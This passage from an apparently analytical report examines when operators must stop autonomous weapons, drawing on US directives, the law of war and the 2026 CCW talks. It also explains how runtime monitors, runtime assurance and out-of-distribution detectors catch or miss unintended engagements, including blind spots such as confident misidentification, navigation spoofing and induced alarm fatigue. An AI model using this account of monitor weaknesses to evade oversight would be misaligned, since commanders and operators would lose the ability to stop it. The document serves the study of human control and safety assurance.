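| Wastes ten minutes inspecting scrap metal, as testers knew it might | Yes, yes, no | No | No | Yes |
| An uncrewed fighter attacks head-on in war | Disputed, yes, probably | No | Depends on whose surprise counts | Probably not |

The scrap metal case is a useful check on the cautious view because the fault is known to everyone. A definition based on surprise would wrongly exclude it from unintended behavior and wrongly include the riverbed. Combining the limits with the purpose gives the best results. This classifies the village, the chase and the scrap metal as unintended, but not the riverbed. The classification of the head-on attack then depends on the mission, as it should.

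On this reading, unforeseen behavior within the parameters is not unintended if the commander would endorse it. Surprise still matters as evidence, because people have less reason to be sure she would endorse something the weapon hasn't done before. The munition circling the parked trucks is within its permitted area and forty-minute limit, but its crew has never seen it do this. The commander would want it there if one of the trucks carries an enemy radar, but would want it gone if the radar is for weather forecasts. The circling looks the same in both cases, and with thirty seconds left, the crew may have no warning other than their own surprise.

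## What is owed once the condition is met

Suppose the crew watching the munition circle the parked trucks decides that this is unintended behavior. The governable principle and the Political Declaration concern people's ability to stop a system, so they do not oblige the crew to stop this one. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to break off an engagement in some circumstances, and the law of war requires people to call off some attacks, but neither rule has "unintended behavior" as its condition.

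### The ability to stop

The governable principle makes a firm commitment about design, because it uses the word "will". The Department of Defense therefore keeps or breaks that commitment mostly before anything goes wrong. The department has fallen short if a munition has AI but no abort command, even if the munition never behaves unexpectedly. If the abort command works, the department has done what the principle requires, even when the crew decides not to use it.

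Together, the principle and the directive's duty of care oblige operators, at most, to consider deactivating a weapon and to have a good reason if they leave it on. The directive requires people who operate these weapons to do so with "appropriate care", and a crew that left a plainly faulty munition running for no reason would hardly be careful. This requirement partly supports the objection that an off switch is pointless unless somebody is expected to use it, but leaving a system on is sometimes the careful choice.

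The final text of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is looser, mainly because of three expressions in its paragraph J:

- States "should" implement appropriate safeguards against failures. The Declaration uses "must" where it refers to existing international law, so the softer verb looks deliberate.
- The safeguards are ones "such as" the ability to respond to unintended behavior. A government that relied on long testing and a very short list of permitted targets could claim to have appropriate safeguards of another kind.
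- The response is "for example" disengaging or deactivating the system. Calling a drone home or taking manual control would also be a response.

The Declaration ends with firmer wording, under which endorsing states "will" implement its measures. They therefore commit to paragraph J as written, including its examples and the qualifier "appropriate", but the Declaration is not legally binding.

Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, offer some guidance on what "appropriate" means. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the Declaration. He and Chris Jenks, a law of war adviser to the US Army, write that safeguards should be stricter when the possible consequences are more serious. On that view, a government would struggle to justify an armed drone that nobody could stop,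 while a payroll program might only need a way to reverse its payments. They also note that lawful conduct can have unintended consequences, so a state may need safeguards even when its conduct complies with the law of war.

The response can also be automated. Steene and Jenks give the example of an AI system that monitors a space rocket and destroys it if necessary, reacting much faster than a person could.

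### The directive's rule: stop or ask

The Department of Defense directive comes closest to a duty to stop in its rule on the limits of an engagement. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time, an area, and other environmental and operational constraints that match what the commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do this "will terminate the engagement" or obtain more operator input before continuing.

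Suppose the loitering munition has one of its forty minutes left when it begins an attack on a moving enemy radar ninety seconds away. It can either break off, or hold back and request more time from the crew. If jamming has cut the link or nobody answers, it has to break off. The engagement must match the commander's intentions as well as the operator's, so an operator cannot grant extra time that the commander has ruled out.

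This is a requirement for how weapons work, and senior reviewers check the design against it before formal development. It does not cover what a commander should do about a munition that keeps operating past its time limit. It also requires only that the engagement end, so a weapon that breaks off one attack may go back to searching if it has time left.

Neither "unintended engagement" nor "unintended behavior" triggers the rule. The munition circling over the trucks may look strange, but it has not started an engagement, so there is nothing to terminate. If it mistakes a weather radar for a military one, the engagement would be unintended, but the munition may be able to finish the attack inside the box with ten minutes to spare, and so keep to its limits of time and area.

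One could reasonably count the permitted type of target among the "operational constraints", and the rule would then cover the weather radar. This would make little practical difference, because software that recognized the mistake would not have chosen that radar. The rule works best for limits that a weapon can measure, such as its position or the time.

An operator-supervised weapon must allow its operator to step in before unacceptable damage occurs. This standard again concerns ability, but it adds a deadline. Because it is part of a definition, a gun that fails it no longer counts as operator-supervised and loses any exemption from senior review it had on that ground, but the gun is not forbidden.

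All weapons under the directive, supervised or not, must have clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate "system functions". The word "functions" allows for partial measures. For example, the crew might switch off the munition's target selection but keep its camera and navigation running.

Engineers must be able to correct software quickly, but the directive sets no deadline for corrections and does not require the weapon to stay out of use until they are made. It does require tests of software changes to confirm that critical safety features still work, which adds time to even a quick repair.

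In the meantime, combatant commanders must use the weapon in a manner consistent with its testing and certification. If a newly discovered fault means the old test results no longer describe the weapon, unrestricted use seems to violate that requirement. This is an inference from several provisions, but it is the best argument that the directive sometimes requires commanders to restrict or ground a weapon.

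### When the law of war requires people to stop

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the attacking side to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, as a hospital does. The same applies if it becomes apparent that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

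These conditions concern the target and the expected harm, regardless of how the weapon is behaving. If a munition is diving at a truck and the crew sees that the truck is an ambulance, they must call off the attack, even if the munition is working perfectly and the commander chose that truck. If the munition is flying erratically over an empty desert, Article 57 requires nothing. The article also does little for friendly forces, because its purpose is to protect civilians and others whom the law shields from attack. A Patriot crew that recognized an allied jet would have strong reasons to hold fire, but they would come from outside the article.

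The ambulance was never a lawful target, but a lawful target can also become unlawful after launch. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the law of war, gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank seldom becomes a civilian object within forty minutes, so this limit would reduce the number of attacks that someone has to call off in time.

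#### To whom it must be apparent

Article 57(2)(a) applies to people who plan or decide on an attack. Article 57(2)(b) does not specify who bears the duty, and lawyers commonly read it as also covering those who carry out the attack. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. A crew with a working abort command has both, but an analyst at a distant headquarters who spots the ambulance on a video feed may have neither, though one would expect her to report it.

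Nothing can become apparent to the munition in the legal sense, because the law of war binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals. The munition's camera might record a red cross on a roof without anyone seeing the picture. The awkward result is that the less closely people watch a weapon, the less becomes apparent to them and the less often they have to stop it.

The rest of Article 57 partly closes this gap. It requires attackers to do everything feasible beforehand to verify their targets, and to choose means and methods that limit harm to civilians. A crew that launches a munition it can neither watch nor recall must therefore settle before launch what another crew could check in flight. This seems right as a statement of the law, but it replaces the duty to stop an attack under way with a duty not to launch one while those questions are unsettled.

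#### What the attacker could know

Courts judge attackers by the information available at the time. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. Lawyers often call this the "reasonable commander" standard. Unlike a photograph taken after the strike, a picture that was on the crew's screen counts against them even if nobody looked at it, because reasonable use of information includes looking at the screen. The standard also allows for the fact that a crew with thirty seconds will notice less than an analyst with an hour.

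"Apparent" also means more than "possible". The crew over the trucks knows only that one may carry a weather radar, so Article 57(2)(b) probably does not yet require an abort. The duty to verify targets still applies, and it is a good reason to suspend any attack while someone checks.

#### The American position

The United States signed the Protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, and President Reagan declined to send it to the Senate in 1987. Article 57 therefore does not bind American forces as treaty law. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally, found a similar rule that requires each side to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend such an attack. The US government accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions but has disputed the study's methods.

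The July 2023 edition of the Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* treats canceling or suspending an attack in response to new information as one such precaution. It also tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. That presumption may matter more to the crew over the trucks than the rule on canceling attacks, because it applies while they are still in doubt. The department has revised the manual several times, so these passages may differ in a later edition.

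The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but this matters little in the clearest cases. Once a crew knows that the truck is an ambulance, letting the munition strike it would amount to a deliberate attack on a protected vehicle, which American rules already forbid. It matters most when the harm is uncertain, because the word "feasible" gives a commander more room to weigh the mission and the safety of her own forces.

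### The United Nations text

A treaty on autonomous weapons could set a more precise condition for deactivation. Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and works by consensus. The most detailed negotiating text came from its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

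The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) says that states should ensure that people can deactivate these weapons "in a timely manner", "and/or" that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralize themselves. This measure does not mention any behavior, so it is even less specific about the trigger than the American principle. "Timely" is an improvement, but because of "and/or", a munition with no abort command would comply if it destroyed itself after forty minutes. Elsewhere, *Rolling text* says that states should reduce the risk of "unintended engagements", which it does not define, through clear interfaces, instructions and training.

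Another provision comes closer to setting a condition for deactivation. It prohibits the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. If this applies throughout a mission, a crew that can no longer tell what its munition might strike would have to stop using it. This would be a better condition than "unintended behavior" because it depends on what people can foresee about the harm. But the text does not specify whether a weapon that was lawful at launch can become unlawful to use in flight.

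From August 31 to September 4, 2026, the experts met for the last time under their mandate. In a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC's delegate pointed out that two of the measures on human control, apparently those on limiting and deactivating weapons, use the word "can". The delegate explained that they required users to be able to do these things, but not necessarily to do them. The ICRC still wanted the measures to be mandatory. Bangladesh was concerned that permissive wording would make safeguards optional, while Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations.

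The chair had a related problem with a paragraph on the manufacture and transfer of unlawful weapons. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, but the chair thought "should" might weaken states' existing obligations. Another United Nations transcript records that he removed the paragraph. A duty to stop would raise the same problem, because Article 57 already binds most of the participating governments and weaker wording might seem to dilute it.

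The group adopted its report in the early hours of September 5. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding and says that Washington sought flexibility, including on human judgment. Four days before the adoption, Human Rights Watch's statement to the *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged delegates to keep "the ability to deactivate or neutralize" a weapon. Neither the Reuters article nor Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) mentions what happened to that measure. The final wording is in the report, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

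Even if the measure survived, it would not oblige anyone to stop a weapon. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated that it did not regard the text as creating new legal obligations or requiring constant human control, according to that day's United Nations transcript. Like the United States, Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on November 21, did not supply a trigger either. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story, notes that any single country can block agreement and that the states did not commit to binding rules. A sharper international rule is therefore possible by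 2028, but the United States and Russia would both have to accept the text, so it may well leave the condition vague.

### From one attack to a whole fleet

People who decide to stop something still have to decide how much to stop. The table lists possible responses, beginning with the most limited.

| Response | Departure it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Break off one attack | A wrong target or excessive expected harm, with no sign of a wider fault | The munition dives at a truck that turns out to be an ambulance |
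| Hold fire and ask | Surprise or doubt, when waiting is safe | It circles parked trucks for no obvious reason |
| Tighten the limits | Behavior that is permitted but conflicts with the commander's purpose | It flies low over a village, so the crew sets a minimum height |
| Switch off one function | A fault that people can isolate | It keeps choosing weather radars, so the crew turns off target selection and keeps the camera |
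| Switch off the whole system | Loss of control, or a fault that nobody can isolate | It ignores commands and leaves the box |
| Ground every system of that type | A cause that identical systems share | A software update makes all such munitions misread the same radar |

The choice depends mainly on how far the cause extends and how much harm could occur before anyone understands it. Some causes fall between a crew's typing mistake, which is local, and a coding error, which is shared. For example, if an enemy has found a way to spoof the munition's navigation, every munition within reach of the transmitter is exposed, but those on another continent may be safe for now. When nobody knows the cause and the weapon can kill many people, it makes sense to begin with a broad stop and narrow it as the facts come in.

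The broader measures can also cause harm. A munition that loses power in flight falls on whatever is beneath it, so over a village it may be safer to steer it clear before switching it off. Grounding a fleet may leave troops without a weapon they depend on, and they may replace it with something less accurate, such as unguided artillery. If the original weapon's error kills one civilian in a thousand strikes and the replacement would kill ten in the same number of strikes, the error is a poor reason to switch.

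### A ship under missile attack

Stopping a weapon can also be more dangerous for the people it protects than letting it continue. Suppose four anti-ship missiles are approaching a frigate with 180 people aboard. The frigate's defensive gun, in automatic mode with operators watching, has destroyed two of them. The other two are 12 kilometers away and, at 300 meters per second, will arrive in 40 seconds. The gun then begins to turn toward the frigate's own helicopter, which is returning with three people on board.

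This is unintended behavior on any sensible reading, and an unintended engagement is perhaps two seconds away. If the operators switch off the whole system, they protect the helicopter from the gun but may lose the ship. A more limited response would be to mark the helicopter as friendly, or to block the gun from firing in that direction while leaving it free to fire at the missiles.

The American rules allow this. The governable principle requires an ability to disengage *or* deactivate, so ending one engagement is enough. The stop-or-ask rule also ends only a single engagement. The standard for operator-supervised weapons refers to "unacceptable levels of damage" without specifying damage to whom, so the loss of a frigate would surely count.

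Article 57 would matter if the gun were turning toward a civilian airliner. Once the operators recognized the airliner, they would have to cancel the attack on it, but they could go on defending the ship against the missiles. If the gun had only one switch, which stopped everything, they would face a much harder choice between sparing the airliner and defending the ship. They would have to use the switch, at least until the gun no longer pointed at the airliner, because they may not knowingly let the gun fire on civilians to save their ship. Such a gun would satisfy the wording of the governable principle, but better controls could avoid that choice.

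Two seconds may be too short for any of this. In Geneva, Singapore's delegate cited air defense in arguing against a proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. The delegate said that threats arrive within seconds and that a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. This is a good argument against relying on a last-second override, but it does not rule out earlier control. Before the attack, the frigate's crew could have blocked the gun from firing along the helicopter's return route.

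People can die when a defensive weapon is not running. In May 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors while the ship's automatic gun was on standby. The gun might not have stopped the missiles, and the crew had put it on standby for reasons other than a fault, but the case shows the danger of leaving a ship without its last defense.

But any crew that believes it is under attack can use this argument. The crew of the USS Gettysburg believed they were under attack when they fired at American jets, and holding fire would have been safer for them. The case for continuing is therefore only as strong as the evidence that the attack is real, and that evidence is weaker for a crew that has just seen its system mistake a helicopter for a missile. If lookouts or another ship's radar have confirmed the two remaining missiles, the gun should keep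 firing, but only at those. Once the missiles are gone, this reason for leaving the gun in automatic mode no longer applies, and the frigate's crew can switch the gun off and warn other ships with the same software.

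## How a departure is detected in time

The frigate's operators can save the helicopter only if they learn in time that the gun is turning toward it. No instrument can directly detect that this behavior is unintended, because that depends on what a person wants as well as on what the weapon does.

Engineers therefore make weapons check proxies, which are quantities that sensors can measure and that tend to be abnormal when something is going wrong. For the loitering munition, these might include its distance from the edge of the box, the minutes since launch, and how closely its image of a truck resembles the images its software was trained on. All of these readings can be normal when the munition is about to attack the wrong truck. Any of them can also give a false alarm when it is doing exactly what its commander wants.

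Even thoroughly tested weapons need these checks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines that rely on learned software, attributes the gap that remains after testing to open environments, incomplete models and uncertain perception.

### From a limit to a response

A runtime monitor is a component that checks a system's inputs or actions during operation and can warn, ask or stop. For a munition that must stay inside its box, it works in five steps:

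1. The commander sets a limit, here the edges of the box. Where nobody can write down a limit, engineers build a model of normal operation from data instead.
2. A sensor takes a reading. The munition's satellite navigation gives its position.
3. Software compares the reading with the limit or the model.
4. If the difference passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.
5. A person or an automatic function responds, for instance by turning the munition back.

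Any of these steps can go wrong. An enemy who spoofs the navigation signal can draw the munition out of the box while every reading shows it inside. On the USS Gettysburg, the alarm step failed, and the sailors on watch did not know that the IFF system was faulty. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive addresses that step by requiring operator interfaces to "provide transparent feedback on system status".

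*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), a paper on monitoring robots, defines detection time as the first moment at which a single score, computed from everything the monitor has observed so far, exceeds a threshold. If the score never exceeds it, the detection time is infinity. A good monitor rarely raises an alarm on runs that succeed and raises one early on runs that fail. These aims conflict, because lowering the threshold brings both earlier alarms and more false ones. The average detection time covers only the failures the monitor caught, so a monitor that misses all the difficult cases can still have a low average.

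An alarm must also leave time to respond. Suppose the munition takes 20 seconds to dive at a truck and cannot pull up in the last 4. If the radio link adds 1 second and an operator needs 8 to look and decide, an alarm is useful only in the first 7 seconds of the dive. An automatic abort would extend this window by 9 seconds, but every false alarm would end an attack.

### Fixed limits

The simplest monitors check whether a munition has exceeded its time or area limits. They catch one that chases a radar outside its permitted area or is still searching after its 40-minute limit, and the directive's terminate-or-ask rule relies mainly on limits of this kind. Because the rules are explicit, engineers can verify that the monitors apply them correctly. But these monitors miss anything that goes wrong within the limits, such as a munition circling low over a village when nobody set a minimum height.

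A limit on target type is much weaker than a time limit. To check the target type, the monitor has to rely on the same targeting software that may have misread the target, but it can check the time against the munition's clock, which runs independently of that software.

### Runtime assurance

Some monitors take over the controls instead of just raising an alarm, an approach known as runtime assurance. In the usual design, called Simplex, a capable but hard-to-verify controller runs the machine until the monitor detects danger, and then a simpler, verified controller takes over.

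The US Air Force already uses a version of it on the F-16. When a jet is about to hit the ground, perhaps because the pilot has lost consciousness, the software pulls it up. According to Air Combat Command, the system should activate only when it has to, since a needless pull-up in a fight would also be dangerous. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory, which developed the system, estimates that it can prevent 98 percent of fatal F-16 crashes of this type.

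Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026) tested a more flexible version on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that had earlier flown mock dogfights under AI control. Their software repeatedly calculates what would happen if it began a backup maneuver at that moment. As long as the maneuver would return the jet to normal flight without breaking a limit, the pilot keeps full control. As the margin shrinks, the software gradually blends in its own commands. It therefore acts while the backup maneuver still works, which is the main requirement for acting "in time".

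The team flew 14 test scenarios in five flights, during which a pilot tried to break the limits. In one, he tried to fly through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet. The jet stayed within its altitude limits and outside the forbidden airspace. It exceeded its 4 g acceleration limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the software's model of them. The guarantee therefore depends on the model's accuracy. The software was also supervising a human pilot, so the flights are indirect evidence about supervising AI.

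Runtime assurance detects unsafe flying but not a misidentified target. A munition can stay at a safe height and within its permitted area, then dive smoothly at the wrong truck. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that such filters mostly protect the vehicle, for example from collisions, and proposes also checking whether the mission could still be completed after a command. That check would catch a munition that wastes its fuel, but not one that misidentifies its target.

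The method also needs a safe fallback. The munition could climb and hold fire, but holding fire may be the most dangerous option for a ship's gun under missile attack.

### Unfamiliar inputs and signs of error

Another approach is to measure how far a new input lies from the training data and flag inputs that are too far away, which researchers call "out of distribution". This can flag images affected by fog or a damaged camera, or a vehicle unlike any in training. The approach relies on software making more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, which is only partly true.

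In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, most of them at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, tested this assumption on radar images of ten types of military vehicle. They trained classifiers on simulated images with added noise, then ran them on 1,345 real ones. A detector flagged any image whose internal representation was unusually far from that of any training image. Across the four classifiers they examined closely, the detector flagged 23 to 56 percent of the misidentified images and 14 to 29 percent of the correctly identified ones. Of the images it did not flag, 8 to 24 percent were misidentified.

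The detector also often erred in the other direction. It flagged about half to nine-tenths of the simulated images without added noise, although the classifiers identified at least 91 percent of those images correctly. Rainey and colleagues concluded that unfamiliarity is not a good proxy for performance. Their classifiers had never trained on real images, so a fielded weapon would probably make fewer errors, but that would not make unfamiliarity a good proxy.

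Software can also overlook something entirely, such as a person in a familiar scene, and a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs may not catch the error. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) studied images in which a common object detector missed people. They scored each monitor by how often it rated a randomly chosen image with a missed person as more suspicious than one without, so guessing would score 50 percent. On 2,693 ordinary photographs, three standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs scored between 52.5 and 54.3 percent.

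The three researchers then trained a monitor on labeled examples of these failures. The monitor compares the object detector's internal signals with those of a general-purpose vision model and rejects images where the two diverge. It scored 92.9 percent. When the monitor's false-alarm rate was set at 5 percent, the object detector found 84.5 percent of the people in the images the monitor accepted, up from 64.3 percent without the monitor.

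The improvement was much smaller on six unfamiliar kinds of image, including cartoons, sketches and bad weather, where the average rose from 29.1 to 34.2 percent. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85 percent for these images too, which its own results contradict. The lower figures are a useful warning because a weapon is likely to meet unfamiliar conditions, though some of the categories, such as cartoons, have little relevance to a battlefield. In bad weather, the most relevant category, the share rose from 66.1 to 71.4 percent.

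A crew may rely on software to find civilians near a radar, and anyone the software misses could become collateral damage. A low confidence score cannot warn the crew about a person the software did not detect. *TRIM* (2026) points out that when a self-driving car misses an object, there may be no candidate detection at all.

### How the monitors compare

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared three monitors for software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The software made an error on about 20 percent of the 2,212 simulated images, which covered 79 runways. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and orientation against fixed ranges. Another checked whether four properties of the image, such as brightness, were unusual. The third compared the software's internal values with those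 from cases it had gotten right.

The percentages below follow from the published results of this experiment and of the radar study.

| Monitor | Errors flagged | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Runway: fixed ranges | 23% | 20% |
| Runway: unusual images | 20% | 19% |
| Runway: internal signs of error | 20% | 8% |
| Runway: all three together | 48% | 39% |
| Radar: unfamiliar images, four classifiers | 23–56% | 14–29% |

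A monitor that raised alarms at random would flag errors and correct outputs at the same rate. By that standard, the first two runway monitors were barely better than chance on these images, while the one that checked for internal signs of error was more than twice as good. Together, the three monitors missed about half the errors and rejected well over a third of the good results, a level of availability that Dario and colleagues judged insufficient for safety-critical use. Fixed ranges still have other uses, because a limit on a weapon may protect something unrelated to its software's accuracy.

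These rates also change with conditions. When the team moderately blurred the images, as if the camera were out of focus, the monitor for unusual images flagged every result, right or wrong, which amounts to switching the system off. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, it caught only about 16 percent of the errors. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in object detectors, where one threshold gives different false-alarm rates under blur, noise or fog. A rate that testers measured in a clear desert may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate on a foggy coast.

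### A confident mistake inside every limit

Suppose the munition is 20 minutes into its mission and well inside the box when it finds a weather radar on a truck. The radar looks much like the military radars in the software's training data, and the software labels it an air-defense radar with 97 percent confidence. The munition begins a smooth dive.

An engagement can be unintended without setting off any alarm. The clock, map and flight controls can all give normal readings while the picture looks familiar and the target's label is on the permitted list. The table shows why each kind of monitor can miss such an engagement.

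| Monitor | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | The munition leaves the box or runs past forty minutes | A wrong target inside the box |
| Runtime assurance | It flies too low to recover | A well-flown attack on the wrong truck |
| Unfamiliar-input detector | Fog, or a vehicle unlike any in training | A weather radar that resembles a military one |
| Trained failure predictor | Some mistakes like those in its training examples | New kinds of mistake |

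The best protection is evidence that does not come from the same software. For instance, a receiver could measure the radar's frequency, and the monitor could raise an alarm if that measurement conflicts with what the camera shows. A second sensor adds weight and expense, which matter in a munition that can be used only once. The check also fails if both sensors are wrong for the same reason, as when an enemy builds a decoy that looks and transmits like the real radar. An operator who looks at the same misleading picture may not provide independent evidence either.

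### How much an alarm is worth

Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it is quite accurate. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10 out of 1,000 engagements would be unintended if they went ahead. A monitor catches 9 of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would be unintended | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Would be intended | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
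| Total | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

On average, 9 of the 58.5 expected alarms are true, or about 15 percent. An alarm is still informative, because it raises the chance that an engagement is unintended from 1 percent to about 15 percent. The absence of an alarm lowers that chance to about 0.1 percent.

This monitor is also better than those in the radar study, where the highest detection rate was 56 percent, with a false alarm rate of 29 percent. At those rates, fewer than 2 alarms in 100 would be true in this example, so an alarm would less than double the crew's initial suspicion.

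Whether a 15 percent chance is high enough to stop depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that the engagement is unintended, *Cs* the cost of wrongly stopping and *Cu* the cost of an unintended engagement. Continuing has an expected cost of *p* × *Cu*. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *Cs*, because it is a mistake only if the engagement would have been intended. Stopping is therefore better when

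*p* × *Cu* > (1 − *p*) × *Cs*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *Cs* / (*Cs* + *Cu*).

If an unintended engagement is ten times as bad as a wrong stop, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent, and the crew should stop. This could apply when the munition is near a town and another can attack the radar tomorrow. If an unintended engagement is only twice as bad, the threshold is 1/3, or about 33 percent, and the crew should continue after the same alarm. That might apply if the radar is about to guide missiles at friendly aircraft and only empty trucks are nearby. Stopping and continuing are equally good when an unintended engagement is 5.5 times as bad as a wrong stop.

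The rule also applies when the monitor raises no alarm. If an unintended engagement were 1,000 times as harmful as a wrong stop, the crew should still stop the weapon, because the remaining 0.1 percent chance of an unintended engagement would be too high. In practice, nobody should launch this weapon where an unintended engagement would be that harmful.

Asking the crew to look at the picture is often better than stopping or continuing at once. Suppose a ten-second look would settle the matter, with a tenth of the loss from a wrong stop. If *Cs* is 1, the loss from looking is 0.1, while the expected loss from stopping at once is about 0.85. The expected loss from continuing is about 1.5 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, so the crew should look in both. The advantage shrinks if the picture is ambiguous and disappears if the crew doesn't have ten seconds.

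### What the stopping rule leaves out

Some legal duties, such as calling off an attack on an ambulance, apply regardless of what is lost by obeying them, so the formula can help only where the law leaves the crew a choice. The formula also puts a lost opportunity and a dead civilian on one scale, and people who disagree about how to weigh them will set different thresholds for the same alarm.

*p* is also uncertain because it depends heavily on how common unintended engagements are, which nobody may know for a new weapon. If the rate in the example were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, only about 2 percent of alarms would be true. At 5 percent, nearly half would be. A crew cannot calculate this during an attack, so commanders and engineers would have to choose thresholds beforehand for different kinds of mission.

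The model also treats each alarm separately, but people remember previous ones. A crew that has seen a dozen false alarms in a row may dismiss the next one without looking, a problem that Zimmermann and colleagues call alarm fatigue. An enemy could exploit this by causing false alarms. A monitor that raises fewer alarms might then protect people better than a more sensitive one, even if it catches fewer errors in the model.

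### Patterns after fielding

Some departures are visible only across many engagements. Before fielding, the senior reviewers must verify that a "monitoring regime is in place" to identify changes in a weapon's environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. The Department of Defense's director of operational test and evaluation is responsible for standards on the data that programs collect after fielding. The directive does not specify how large a change must be before the weapon needs more testing.

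*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes single unfamiliar inputs from shifts in the data as a whole, and argues that monitoring has to detect both. A shift can be obvious in the total even if no single case looks unusual. Suppose the monitor in the example normally flags about 6 percent of engagements, or 12 in 200, but flags 30 of the first 200 after units move to a new valley. Each crew sees only its own alarm, which looks like earlier false alarms. But if nothing had changed and the engagements were independent, the chance of 30 or more alarms would be less than one in 100,000.

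The records can also point to a cause. If five units each abort an attack on a weather radar, each crew may log it as an isolated incident. An analyst who compares the logs may find that all five radars were the same model, and testers can then check how the software classifies that model. This would justify a correction across the whole fleet, which no single crew had enough evidence to request.

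To detect a departure, someone has to know what the weapon actually hit. A munition that mistakes a weather radar for a military one will report a destroyed military radar, and the explosion destroys its camera. Unless people check the site independently, the strike will be recorded as a success. The services would therefore need to inspect some of the strikes that raised no alarm. In the example, there are 941 or 942 of these, of which about one is unintended, and a random check of 100 would have only an 11 percent chance of finding it. If a shared coding error had caused 20 unintended strikes among them, the same check would find at least one about 90 percent of the time.

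## Who judges that behavior is unintended

Monitors and inspections can show that a weapon did something unusual, but a person still has to decide whether anyone intended it. Directive 3000.09 divides that decision among many people rather than assigning it to one official. Most of them finish their part before the weapon is used, and none has all the relevant information.

### Before use

Engineers and testers establish what behavior is normal. They know the software better than its users will, including faults they found and chose to tolerate, but they know little about future missions. A test team can measure how often the loitering munition confuses weather radars with military ones, but it cannot know that a commander will send the munition into a valley where a relief convoy is due.

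The Department of Defense makes the services responsible for designing and testing these weapons and for having lawyers review them. The lawyers must address whether the "intended acquisition, procurement, or modification" of a weapon is consistent with domestic and international law. They can conclude that the munition is lawful to use against radars in open country, but they cannot rule on a strike that nobody has planned yet.

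The senior officials who approve a weapon must verify that it will keep its engagements within limits that match "commander and operator intentions". No particular commander or operator is involved at that stage, so the officials have to imagine what a typical one would want. Their approval covers specific algorithms, missions, environments, targets and expected enemy countermeasures, and it may not cover a modified weapon that differs substantially in any of these. The approval is therefore the closest thing in the directive to an official description of normal use.

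Someone also has to judge whether a difference is substantial. A service can ask the department's Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group whether a weapon needs senior approval, but the directive does not require it to. The service that wants to field an upgrade may therefore be the first to judge whether it is new enough to need a review.

For weapons that shoot down drones, officials now have less time for such judgments. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum that Hegseth signed on September 28, 2026. Under the memorandum, lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside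 the risk of using the weapon.

Delay can cost lives when troops have no other defense against drones. But many of these weapons probably qualify for the directive's exemption for operator-supervised defenses, so the safety and legal reviews may be the main outside check before anyone uses them.

### During use

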